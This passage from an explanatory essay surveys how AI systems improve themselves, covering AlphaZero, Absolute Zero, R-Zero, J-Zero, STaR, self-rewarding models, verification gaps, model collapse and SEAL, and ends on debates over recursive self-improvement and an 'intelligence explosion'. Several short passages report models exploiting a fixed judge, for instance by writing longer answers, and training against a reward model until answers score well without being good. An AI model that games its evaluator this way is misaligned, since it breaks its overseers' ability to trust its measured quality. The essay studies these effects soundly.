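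The search relies on the network's own probabilities and forecasts, but it can find better moves than the network alone because it also applies the rules of the game. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, because giving away the queen usually loses, but in this position it forces checkmate two moves later. A few of the 800 continuations try the sacrifice, and some of them reach checkmate, which the rules score as a win. The search then tries the sacrifice more and more often, until most of the continuations begin with it. Training raises the network's probability for the sacrifice in this position and similar ones, so the next search can look further ahead.

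By Aquinas's standard, the search is a teacher in this position because it has an explicit answer that the network lacks. The search can still be wrong. In the opening, 800 continuations will seldom reach the end of the game, so it depends heavily on the network's forecasts. If the two learned only from each other, they could converge on the same mistake, just as Samuel's program could have rated every position as equal. Learning from the actual results of games makes this much less likely.

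According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the apprentice learns depends on how much better the expert plays and how closely the apprentice can imitate it. Once the search finds nothing better than the network's own proposal, **π** equals **p** and the network can learn nothing more from the search.

### What people gave AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of each game that they gave AlphaZero. It had the complete rules, which it used to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's inputs and outputs matched the shape of the board, with separate layers for each kind of piece and for facts such as the right to castle. The researchers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to the search, and counted overlong games as draws.

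They also chose the network's architecture, the search method, the loss, the update rule and its step sizes. Some of these choices mattered less than others. For example, describing chess and shogi moves as one long list instead of arranging them on a board slowed training slightly but gave almost the same final result.

Stockfish contained far more knowledge about how to win than AlphaZero was given, including a book of openings, tables of perfect endgame play, and hand-made measures of king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero used none of these. Its developers specified what counted as a win and left it to discover how to win.

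### A language model that sets its own problems

When a system learns a two-player game by playing against itself, its opponent gets harder to beat as it improves. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so someone must choose problems of a suitable difficulty and check the answers.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model set its own programming problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

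One program the model wrote searched a list for a run of numbers that added up to a target. The task was to find an input that made the program return 1. The model tried several lists in its reasoning before arriving at 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. This input differed from the one the model had written when it set the problem, but it counted as correct because the program returned 1 when run in Python.

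Python also filters the problems, rejecting programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs across two runs. Training began with a single trivial program, which returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For setting a problem, it earns 1 minus its own success rate over several attempts, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. A problem it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns it 0.875 for setting the problem, and one it solves half the time earns it 0.5. The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

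The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights from the open Qwen2.5 family. The coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

In a control experiment on the general-purpose version, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve problems but not to set them. Its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about four fifths of the gain from training it to do both, which raised the score to 46.8. Showing the model its own earlier problems as examples made more difference than training it to set problems. Without those examples, the score was only 43.8, possibly because the new problems were less varied.

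### Voting on the answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the same base model, a Challenger and a Solver, without a code executor. The Challenger writes a mathematics question, the Solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half of the answers match. The Solver then trains only on the questions, out of 8,000 candidates, for which three to seven of the ten answers match.

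A vote can easily choose the wrong answer. Suppose the Solver tries a question ten times and answers 12 four times, 15 three times, and three other numbers once each. The method keeps this question and rewards the Solver for answering 12. If the right answer is 15, training on this question makes the Solver worse.

The method still helped for a while. The score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion weights, rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics benchmarks, though the abstract gives the gain as 6.49 points. The same model reached only 45.0 with an untrained Challenger, and scored 3.7 points higher after one round with a trained one. Learning to set questions seems to have mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

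The gains didn't last. A model with 0.6 billion weights performed best after the first round and the 4-billion-weight model after the third, and further rounds made both worse. Huang and colleagues found that larger models took longer to decline, but every size they tried eventually did.

Filtering also mattered. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above its score of 26.3 before any training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports an even stronger effect in experiments where a proposer writes programs and a solver predicts their output. Removing the check on proposed programs made training collapse irreversibly, whatever the rewards. Training also collapsed in a tiny programming language with only 15 operators, so the quirks of Python were not the cause. When the solver's reward didn't depend on the true answers, giving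 the proposer access to them made the collapse faster.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Several systems extend self-play to other problems whose answers a computer can check. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that handle both pictures and text. One role invents a visual question, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that search for information, and reports that they match or beat strong systems trained on ready-made questions and answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies it to optimisation problems. It discards problems that the model always or never solves, whereas Absolute Zero keeps them but gives no reward for setting them.

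Creative writing and personal advice don't have answers of this kind. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) includes these tasks by adding a Judge, a separate model that scores the Solver's answers. If the Judge never changes, the Solver eventually improves to the point where the Judge can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. But if the Judge learns from the same process it supervises, it is unclear where new information about quality would come from.

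Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The Solver should answer better than the Challenger, since only the Solver practises answering. An answer built from the answers to easier sub-questions should also be better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt. The Judge trains on these pairs, so the answer it learns to prefer doesn't depend on its own scores.

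The researchers checked these assumptions with an outside model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later, as the questions got harder. The pieced-together answers won only 21% of comparisons at first and didn't win more than half until the fourth round, so for three rounds that half of the method mostly trained the Judge on the wrong preference. Their win rate later rose to between 70% and 80%.

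Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero raised the average score on open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 20.8, and on those with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4. It was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. In the same tests, R-Zero peaked after two rounds, and a version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge levelled off after about three. About two thirds of the open-ended gain came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval. On the harder Arena-Hard, scores stayed below 5%.

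Researchers have extended self-play to problems without exact checks, but not really from "zero data". The Judge began as a reward model that other developers had trained on preference data curated by people and AI together. Chu and colleagues also stopped training each system when its benchmark averages began to fall and kept the version from just before the drop, so the system didn't have to detect its own decline.

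### Was the knowledge already there?

One objection, similar to Samuel's reply to Wiener, is that these systems learned nothing new. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from every position, so everything true that AlphaZero learned about good moves was implied by the rules people had given it.

A game's rules can imply knowledge without making it usable. *Learning to Play* gives the number of chess positions as about 10⁴⁷. Stockfish, which examines 70 million positions a second, would need more than 10³¹ years to look at each of them once. AlphaZero's training used at most 2.9 billion positions, so the network must have found patterns that carry over to positions it had never seen. The Hex network shows even more clearly what the computation achieved, since it could choose good moves immediately where a plain search needed 10,000 simulations.

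This reply covers only knowledge that follows from the rules. No amount of self-play would tell AlphaZero who the world chess champion is.

The objection is stronger against language models. Zero-data self-play starts from "nothing but a base model", as the survey by Chen and colleagues puts it, and that model has already learned from programs, mathematics and worked solutions that people wrote. Self-play may mostly train the model to use what it learned from that material.

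Some of the evidence from Absolute Zero fits this explanation. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so the larger models, which probably had more knowledge to draw on, gained more. On problems like those it practised, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger two continued. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points. The code-trained version of Qwen2.5 started behind the general-purpose version in mathematics but finished slightly ahead, which suggests that its existing skill with programs helped it learn.

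These results don't rule out real learning, because a more capable student might also discover more. A better test would give the untrained model many attempts at the problems that only the trained model seems able to solve. If it gets them right once in a hundred attempts, self-play has mostly made an existing ability reliable. If it never succeeds in thousands of attempts, self-play has probably added a new ability.

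Making an ability reliable is still useful, and in that sense the reply about chess applies here too. But nobody showed AlphaZero a good chess move, so people deserve more of the credit for what Absolute Zero can do, since they wrote many of the solutions from which Absolute Zero's base model had learned.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoid this difficulty by training without human text. Their system uses self-play to generate its own training data, searching for programs whose output is useful for the learner. The programs are written for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Neither the generator nor the learner trains on natural data, yet the learner's errors in predicting natural data fall steadily as the researchers use more computing power for self-play.

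That improvement can't come from human text stored in the weights. Presumably the learner picks up general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that also occur in natural data. Cowsik and colleagues call the work an initial proof of concept, and better prediction is still far from solving mathematics problems. The limit from chess also applies here, since the system can't work out the capital of France by running programs unrelated to France.

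### The five parts of learning

The comparison below uses Absolute Zero as the language-model system because Python, unlike a vote or a learned judge, computes the right answer.

| | AlphaZero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or experience | Its own games, starting from random weights | Its own problems and attempts, starting from a model trained on existing text |
| Evaluator | The rules, which people supplied, and a search that engineers designed and the network guides | Python, which people supplied |
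| Update rule | Gradient descent on a loss that engineers chose | A reinforcement learning method that engineers designed |
| What to practise next | Positions from its own games, with some randomness that engineers added | Problems that the model writes, within three types and for a reward that engineers chose |
| Which changes to keep | Every update; engineers choose when to stop | Every update; engineers choose when to stop |

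AlphaZero relies less on people for its experience than Absolute Zero does, but Absolute Zero has more freedom in choosing what to practise. It can write a program that nobody has written before, whereas AlphaZero can only reach different positions in a game that people chose. Both can run for a long time without anyone marking their answers, but only because people had already supplied a reliable way to mark them.

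Neither system changes its own update rule. AlphaZero updates its weights by the same procedure throughout training, except that the step size shrinks on a schedule engineers set in advance. But its search gets stronger because it uses the improving network, and this gives the network better examples to learn from as training goes on.

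## Learning from a system's own judgement of its answers

Before a model can usefully train on its own output, something has to tell the good answers from the bad ones. Running code in Python can check what a program outputs, but this kind of check isn't available for tasks such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. For these tasks, the option that needs the fewest extra resources is to have the model judge its own answers.

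Researchers call the general method self-training. A model samples several answers to each question. An evaluator then scores them, which is the hardest step. A filter drops the poor answers, and the model trains on the rest. The retrained model then starts the next round.

### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

An early version of the loop still relied on people for the right answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), trained a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Written reasoning is expensive to collect from people, so the model produced its own. They used GPT-J, which has about 6 billion weights, and repeated four steps:

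1. After seeing a few worked examples, the model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and keeps only the reasoning that led to a right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps this reasoning too, if it ends correctly, but deletes the hint.
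4. The original model trains on everything the program kept, and the result writes the reasoning for the next round.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. The fourth step starts from the original model each time to avoid overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

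On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it saw only worked examples and 72.5% after this training. It scored 60.0% when trained directly on the answers without any reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with direct training. On school mathematics problems, the gain over direct training was smaller in absolute terms, from 5.8% to 10.7%.

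The answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A guess is right one time in five, so some bad reasoning gets through, and more would get through with yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted examples that just asserted that the chosen answer fitted the question, without explaining why. They also tried sampling more randomly to collect more right answers, but this made the trained models worse because more of those answers came with bad reasoning.

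Despite its name, the Self-Taught Reasoner used a human answer key throughout. It teaches itself in the second of the six senses set out earlier, by learning from its own attempts.

### Using the model as its own judge

A request such as "help me plan a birthday party" has no answer key, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model mark its own responses. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 examples of requests with good human responses. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of marking. The model had written these itself, and the researchers had kept them only if the marks ranked responses in the same order as people had.

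In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new request and scored each one out of 5, following instructions to give one point for each of several qualities, such as relevance and completeness. Because its scores for the same response varied, the model scored every response three times and the researchers used the average. They then used a method called direct preference optimisation to train the model to make the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

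GPT-4 judged the model's responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons before it trained on its own marks, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. It also got better at ranking responses as people did, which is the more interesting result for self-teaching because it gave the second round a better judge than the first. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off eventually.

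The training improved most kinds of response but not mathematics or logical reasoning. The researchers took this to mean that the model was mainly making better use of what it already knew. The training also relied on more outside help than the paper's title suggests. People supplied examples and a marking scheme, a separate, unchanging model wrote the new requests, and another company's model, Claude 2, helped to decide when to stop training.

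Later researchers tried to improve the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the result. If the judge never changes, a model can learn to exploit its weaknesses, for instance by writing longer answers. Meta-Rewarding addresses this problem, which J-Zero also had to solve. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses self-rewarding's weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

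### How good a checker has to be

A model could improve by learning from answers accepted by an imperfect checker. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns to match the accepted answers, its accuracy could rise from 40% to about 75%.

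Now suppose the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, say 50%. It accepts 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the share of right answers stays at 40%. Training on these answers teaches the model nothing about which ones are right. Accepting only 10% of each wouldn't help, since that would leave 4 right answers and 6 wrong ones. A checker that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, perhaps because they sound more confident, lowers the share of right answers.

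Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurement. If J(f) is the average score of a model f, and f[w] is the same model after a checker g has filtered or reweighted its answers, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

where û is the checker's score for an answer and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The gap in the first example is 75 − 40 = 35 percentage points. Self-improvement is the case where f and g are the same model.

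Even with a good checker, the model's answers must vary enough for the filter to select among them, and training must accurately reproduce the answers that pass.

The example also shows why repeated rounds may stop helping. After one round, a quarter of the model's answers are wrong. If the checker's mistakes were independent from round to round, it would again catch 80% of the wrong answers, and the share of right ones would rise to about 93%. But if the checker makes the same mistakes consistently, the wrong answers the model has just learned are ones the checker accepts, so it now accepts everything and accuracy stays at 75%.

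### Measurements of the gap

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had a model check each answer once. They used models that had only been pretrained, so that instruction tuning wouldn't confound the results.

The smallest models mostly had no gap, or a negative one, on school mathematics, even though they got some questions right. Larger models did better, and with the more reliable checking methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model answered and another checked, a larger checker widened the gap, while a larger answerer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

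The kind of question mattered too. For Qwen-2 models, the results on trivia and on small sudoku puzzles were very different:

| | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: answers right before filtering | 29.09% | 41.45% |
| Trivia: gap, in percentage points | 0.79 at best | 0.28 at best |
| Sudoku: answers right before filtering | 2.09% | 8.82% |
| Sudoku: gap, in percentage points | −0.07 | 16.99 |

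Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that doesn't know when a bridge opened can't do much better by reviewing its own guess. A finished sudoku, by contrast, is easy to check in principle, by looking for repeated numbers. The largest model roughly tripled its sudoku accuracy by judging its own answers, but the smaller one didn't improve. Song and colleagues suggest, as a guess after the fact, that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but few checked sudokus.

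So a task can be easy to check without a particular model being able to check it.

Repeating the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion weights reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. For the 7- and 14-billion-weight models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round. The excess came from the models learning to put their answers in the format the test required, so the benchmark score overstated how much their mathematics had improved.

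Training also reduced the variety of the models' answers. Trained models were more likely than the originals to get at least one answer right in a few attempts at each question, but less likely when given many attempts. Training had made the common right answers more reliable while removing some rare ones that the checker failed to recognise. This is the test proposed earlier for Absolute Zero, applied to a different method, and the result favours the view that self-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

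Combining checks that fail in different ways can widen the gap. For the 72-billion-weight model, the three checking methods gave gaps of 2.08 to 2.51 points when used separately and 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three. The 35-point gap in the worked example is much larger and shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Can a model gain information from its own output?

There is a general argument that self-training can't work. It relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality, and it goes like this:

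1. Without outside feedback, the retrained model depends only on the old model and some random numbers.
2. Processing what one already has can't add information about the world.
3. So the retrained model has no more information about the world than the old one.
4. So it can't be better.

If W is the world and θ₀ and θ₁ are the old and new weights, then I(W; θ₁) ≤ I(W; θ₀), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

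The first three lines are sound, but the fourth doesn't follow, because a system can have information without being able to use it. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so anyone who has the number has, in theory, complete information about them, but still has to find them. A model that can multiply could try pairs until it reached 83 × 97, then train on the result and give the answer at once the next time. Its answers would improve even though it had gained no new information about the world.

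STaR offers some evidence for this. GPT-J was trained twice on the same answer key, once with only the answers and once with its own written reasoning as well, and it scored 12.5 points higher with the reasoning. The only extra information people supplied for the second run was a few worked examples. Part of the gain probably came from having the model write out its reasoning during testing, which gave it more computation per question. That also fits the reply, since the fourth line of the argument leaves out computation.

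The argument holds for facts that the model never learned and can't derive, which explains the tiny gap on trivia. But it doesn't apply to a loop with an outside evaluator. Each time a person or program marks an answer right or wrong, it adds at most one bit of information, and a few thousand marks may be enough for the model to learn which of its existing habits are reliable.

### Sharpening

If self-training adds no information, any improvement must come from something already in the model that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that this is the model's own preference among complete answers. They call shifting a model towards the answers it rates most highly "sharpening".

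The simplest rating is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. A model doesn't always produce its most likely answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. After "A" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "B" it continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that takes the most likely token at each step starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer. Finding the highest-scoring answer can be extremely hard when answers are hundreds of tokens long, even though scoring a given answer is easy.

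The researchers tested this by drawing up to 50 answers to each question and choosing the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task tested. Compared with taking the likeliest token at each step, it helped at least one model on every task, but not every model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Training on the chosen answers then built some of the improvement into the weights, so the model no longer needed to draw as many answers.

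More samples sometimes made the results worse. A weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Short answers also tend to have higher probabilities because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, so the method sometimes picked answers with too little reasoning.

The number of samples needed also depends on how likely the starting model is to give the best answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, the model will need around a thousand samples to find the answer. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that a reinforcement-learning method with deliberate exploration can avoid this dependence in some cases, though their clearest example is a very simplified kind of model.

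Sharpening can make a model more confident in the answer it gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. In one version of the method, training squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong one 40% of the time, one round raises the right answer to 69% and a second to about 84%. If the model instead gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same two rounds lower it to 31% and then to about 16%.

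*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies this kind of repeated loop mathematically, with the current model's own probabilities as the reward in every round. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantees now appearing for such loops as narrow but the first of their kind. They also cite Tan and colleagues, who show that rewards tied to confidence favour the mistakes a model is surest of.

### Why models struggled to correct themselves

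A model that can recognise good answers may still fail to improve its own by reviewing them. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their reasoning without outside feedback on whether it was right. The models largely failed to correct their mistakes, and their answers often got worse.

A model can easily lower its score by revising its own answers. Suppose it gets 70 questions out of 100 right, then spoils 10% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones. It loses 7 and gains 4.5, so its score falls to 67.5. To break even, it would have to correct about 23% of its mistakes. A model that starts with a higher score has more right answers to lose.

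Self-training can succeed despite this because it requires less of the model's judgement. A filter can discard every doubtful answer, since training doesn't require an answer to every question. But a model that revises its only answer has to produce a better one, starting from its own mistaken reasoning.

The result is now historical, since it concerned older models that relied on prompting alone. Later work has mostly made it more precise. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop, a study in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds on four kinds of task. New information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round increased the new information again.

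Another analysis in the survey found that unaided correction still has some value when the requirements are explicit. For example, a model can count the lines of its sonnet more easily than it can find a flaw in a proof. Developers have also begun to train models directly to revise their answers. A system called ThinkTwice alternates between solving a problem and refining the solution. It rewards both steps for a correct final answer, using a signal that still comes from outside the model.

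A more surprising method, Self-Verified Distillation, starts with only questions and uses no answers, tools or outside teacher. The model is prompted to check its own solutions, then trains on the ones that pass. Chen and colleagues report that this improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. So a model's judgement of its own reasoning may be good enough to choose training examples even when it isn't good enough to repair a particular answer, as in the 2023 result.

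### Model collapse

If nothing filters the output, training each generation of a model on text that the previous one wrote leads to what researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* in 2024. The models first lose the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles, and then degenerate more generally.

Rare things disappear partly by chance. Suppose 1% of the documents a model writes mention a certain rare bird, and the next model trains on a random sample of 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the bird is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In that case the new model never learns about the bird. In a closed loop, where each model trains only on the previous model's output, no later model learns about it either. Larger samples make such losses slower.

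An obvious remedy is to keep the human documents in the training set and add each generation's output to them, so that every new model still trains on the text about the bird. The K2-Horizon models, for example, are capable despite the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining.

Keeping the data prevents the simple kind of collapse in the example, but may not solve every problem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a very small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model, though the model wouldn't necessarily get worse with each generation.

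The 2024 experiments left out the filtering and fresh data that practical systems use, so they are a poor forecast of what developers will see. Recent theory is more careful about the conditions under which models degrade. Chen and colleagues discuss a 2026 argument by Zenil that models degenerate if the share of outside information in their training shrinks towards zero. They conclude that loops with no outside information do degrade, that practical systems needn't be so isolated, and that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

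Filtering out wrong answers doesn't automatically preserve variety. A checker that accepts only true sentences could still let a model forget a rarer bird, because a model that writes only about sparrows never writes anything false about the other bird. Song and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem, the loss of rare right answers, in a loop that had a filter.

### Models that write their own training data

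In STaR and Self-Rewarding Language Models, engineers decided how the model would train, and the model supplied answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) gives the model some control over its training. In this method, called SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit" containing new training examples and, optionally, settings such as the step size.

One test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model reads a passage, for example about a bridge, and writes a list of statements that follow from it, such as when the bridge opened and which towns it connects. A training program fine-tunes the model on that list. The model must then answer questions about the bridge without seeing the passage, so it can rely only on its weights.

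A second, slower loop runs around this one. The model writes several different self-edits, and the program tries each one and uses the scores on the questions as rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the more useful kinds of self-edit, so it learns to write material that it learns well from.

Training directly on the passages gave a score of 33.5%. Training on self-edits, after the model was trained to write them, gave 47.0%. This was also better than training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. A possible explanation from machine teaching is that the best training material depends on how the learner learns. SEAL's reward came from the learner's own results, so it could adapt the self-edits to that model.

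The argument about information does not rule out SEAL, because the facts came from the passages and people supplied the questions that determined the reward. The model contributed a better way of putting the facts into its own weights.

The weakness of this design is catastrophic forgetting, since a reward based on questions about the new passage doesn't penalise a self-edit for overwriting what the model learned from earlier ones. After learning about a hundred bridges one at a time, the model might remember the last few well and the first few badly. Mixing in old questions would help, but it would require storing them and doing extra computation every time.

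*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out how much of the procedure stays fixed. A self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the code around the model, but both SEAL and the paper's own system limit it to training data and settings, which a fixed update rule then applies. SEAL chooses its training data, and sometimes how large a training step to take, but it can't replace gradient descent with a better method.

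SEAL resembles test-time training, a broader family of methods that change a model's weights while people are using it. Niu and colleagues describe versions that need no labels. Some train the model to be more confident on the new data, which amounts to sharpening, and others treat the most common of its sampled answers as correct, as R-Zero did. These methods can help when conditions change slightly, such as when fog obscures road signs but the model still identifies most of them correctly. If it gets most of them wrong, training it to be more confident makes it perform worse.

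Newer variants fine-tune the model on material it prepares for the current question, or give it a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into its weights. Chen and colleagues surveyed 87 papers on test-time training, many of which adapt older ideas to language models.

### Ranking the evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels, from most to least reliable. They noticed across the papers that systems with better evaluators have generally shown stronger self-improvement, but they don't present this pattern as a measured law.

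| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | A proof checker | They apply only where people can state the task formally |
| Execution feedback | Running a program against a set of tests | A faulty program can pass every test |
| Learned judges | The model marking responses out of 5 | The judge may be no more competent than the writer, and training can exploit its biases |
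| Intrinsic signals | The probability of an answer, or a vote among samples | Confident mistakes score well |

The lower levels cover more tasks, so developers use them despite their faults. A proof checker, for example, cannot evaluate a birthday plan. An answer key like STaR's is not a separate level, but it works much like a set of tests, since it catches wrong answers but misses bad reasoning that leads to a correct one.

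The ranking is a useful guide to kinds of evaluator, but it can be wrong about particular ones. Whether a loop improves depends on how often the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers from the model in question. A hastily written test suite might pass half of all faulty programs, while a good judge passes only a fifth. The judge would then be the better filter, at least until the model learned to exploit it.

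That last condition matters because training against an evaluator can make it less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues showing that as a system trains harder against a learned reward model, the true quality of its answers rises, peaks and then falls, because the system finds answers that score well without being good. A checker's error rates on earlier answers may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates after further training.

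Even a sound evaluator doesn't guarantee steady progress. The survey also covers experiments by Lin in which models learned to write code with a verifiable reward. The share of problems they solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of keeping the weights from drifting didn't prevent the collapse. Since the rewards were correct, the fault must have been in how the training used them.

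## What the word "recursive" adds to self-improvement

Most of the systems described so far changed the model but kept the same training method. STaR wrote its own reasoning and SEAL wrote its own training examples, but gradient descent still worked as engineers had set it up. A system could in principle also help improve the method, so that the next round of improvement goes better than the last. Many researchers reserve "recursive" for this, but others use it for something weaker or much stronger.

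### From Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, presents this alongside a related idea from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones.

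*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as describing a feedback process in the development of technology, which could involve many machines and the people who work with them. The argument doesn't require a program to edit its own code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, focused on a single program, the "seed AI". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his 2007 description of it as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is unclear, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it.

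Yudkowsky didn't think human progress was recursive in a strong sense. People had invented writing, science and computers, which helped them invent more, but the brain doing the inventing had hardly changed in ten thousand years. He argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008. The collected debate includes an essay called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", after Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who built tools to help people build better tools.

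The essay "Recursive Self-Improvement" followed on 1 December 2008. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarizes its main claim that a process good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when turned on itself. That is, it should stall or take off very fast, and steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. So from early on the phrase combined a claim about structure, that the process works on itself, with a prediction about speed.

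### Definitions that don't fit together

Authors have since distinguished these ideas in different ways. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In his newsletter that month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up in a compounding way. A laboratory whose staff still made every important decision could meet only the prosaic definition.

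A research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" by the kind of feedback they require. According to the note, everyone agrees that the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep the growth rate rising, or for a fully autonomous process.

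The note puts the forum LessWrong in the any-feedback group, which is debatable. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the term more narrowly, requiring a system to improve its own ability to make self-improvements. The entry then assumes that each step will yield exponentially more than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement would cover almost any technology humans have ever used, since even a blacksmith can use a hammer to make a better hammer. They avoid giving the term a technical meaning and instead study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

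Most of these definitions use one or more of three criteria: the means of improvement must itself improve (procedure), the process must need no people (autonomy), and progress must keep speeding up (acceleration). Yampolskiy and LessWrong start from the procedure and expect acceleration to follow, while Favaro and Clark's definition requires autonomy.

Each criterion can hold without the others. Suppose a laboratory's coding agent writes a tool that shortens each experiment from ten hours to eight, and the staff check it and install it. The improvement procedure is now better, but people are still involved. If the last advance took 100 experiments and the next one takes 125, both need 1,000 hours, so progress hasn't accelerated either.

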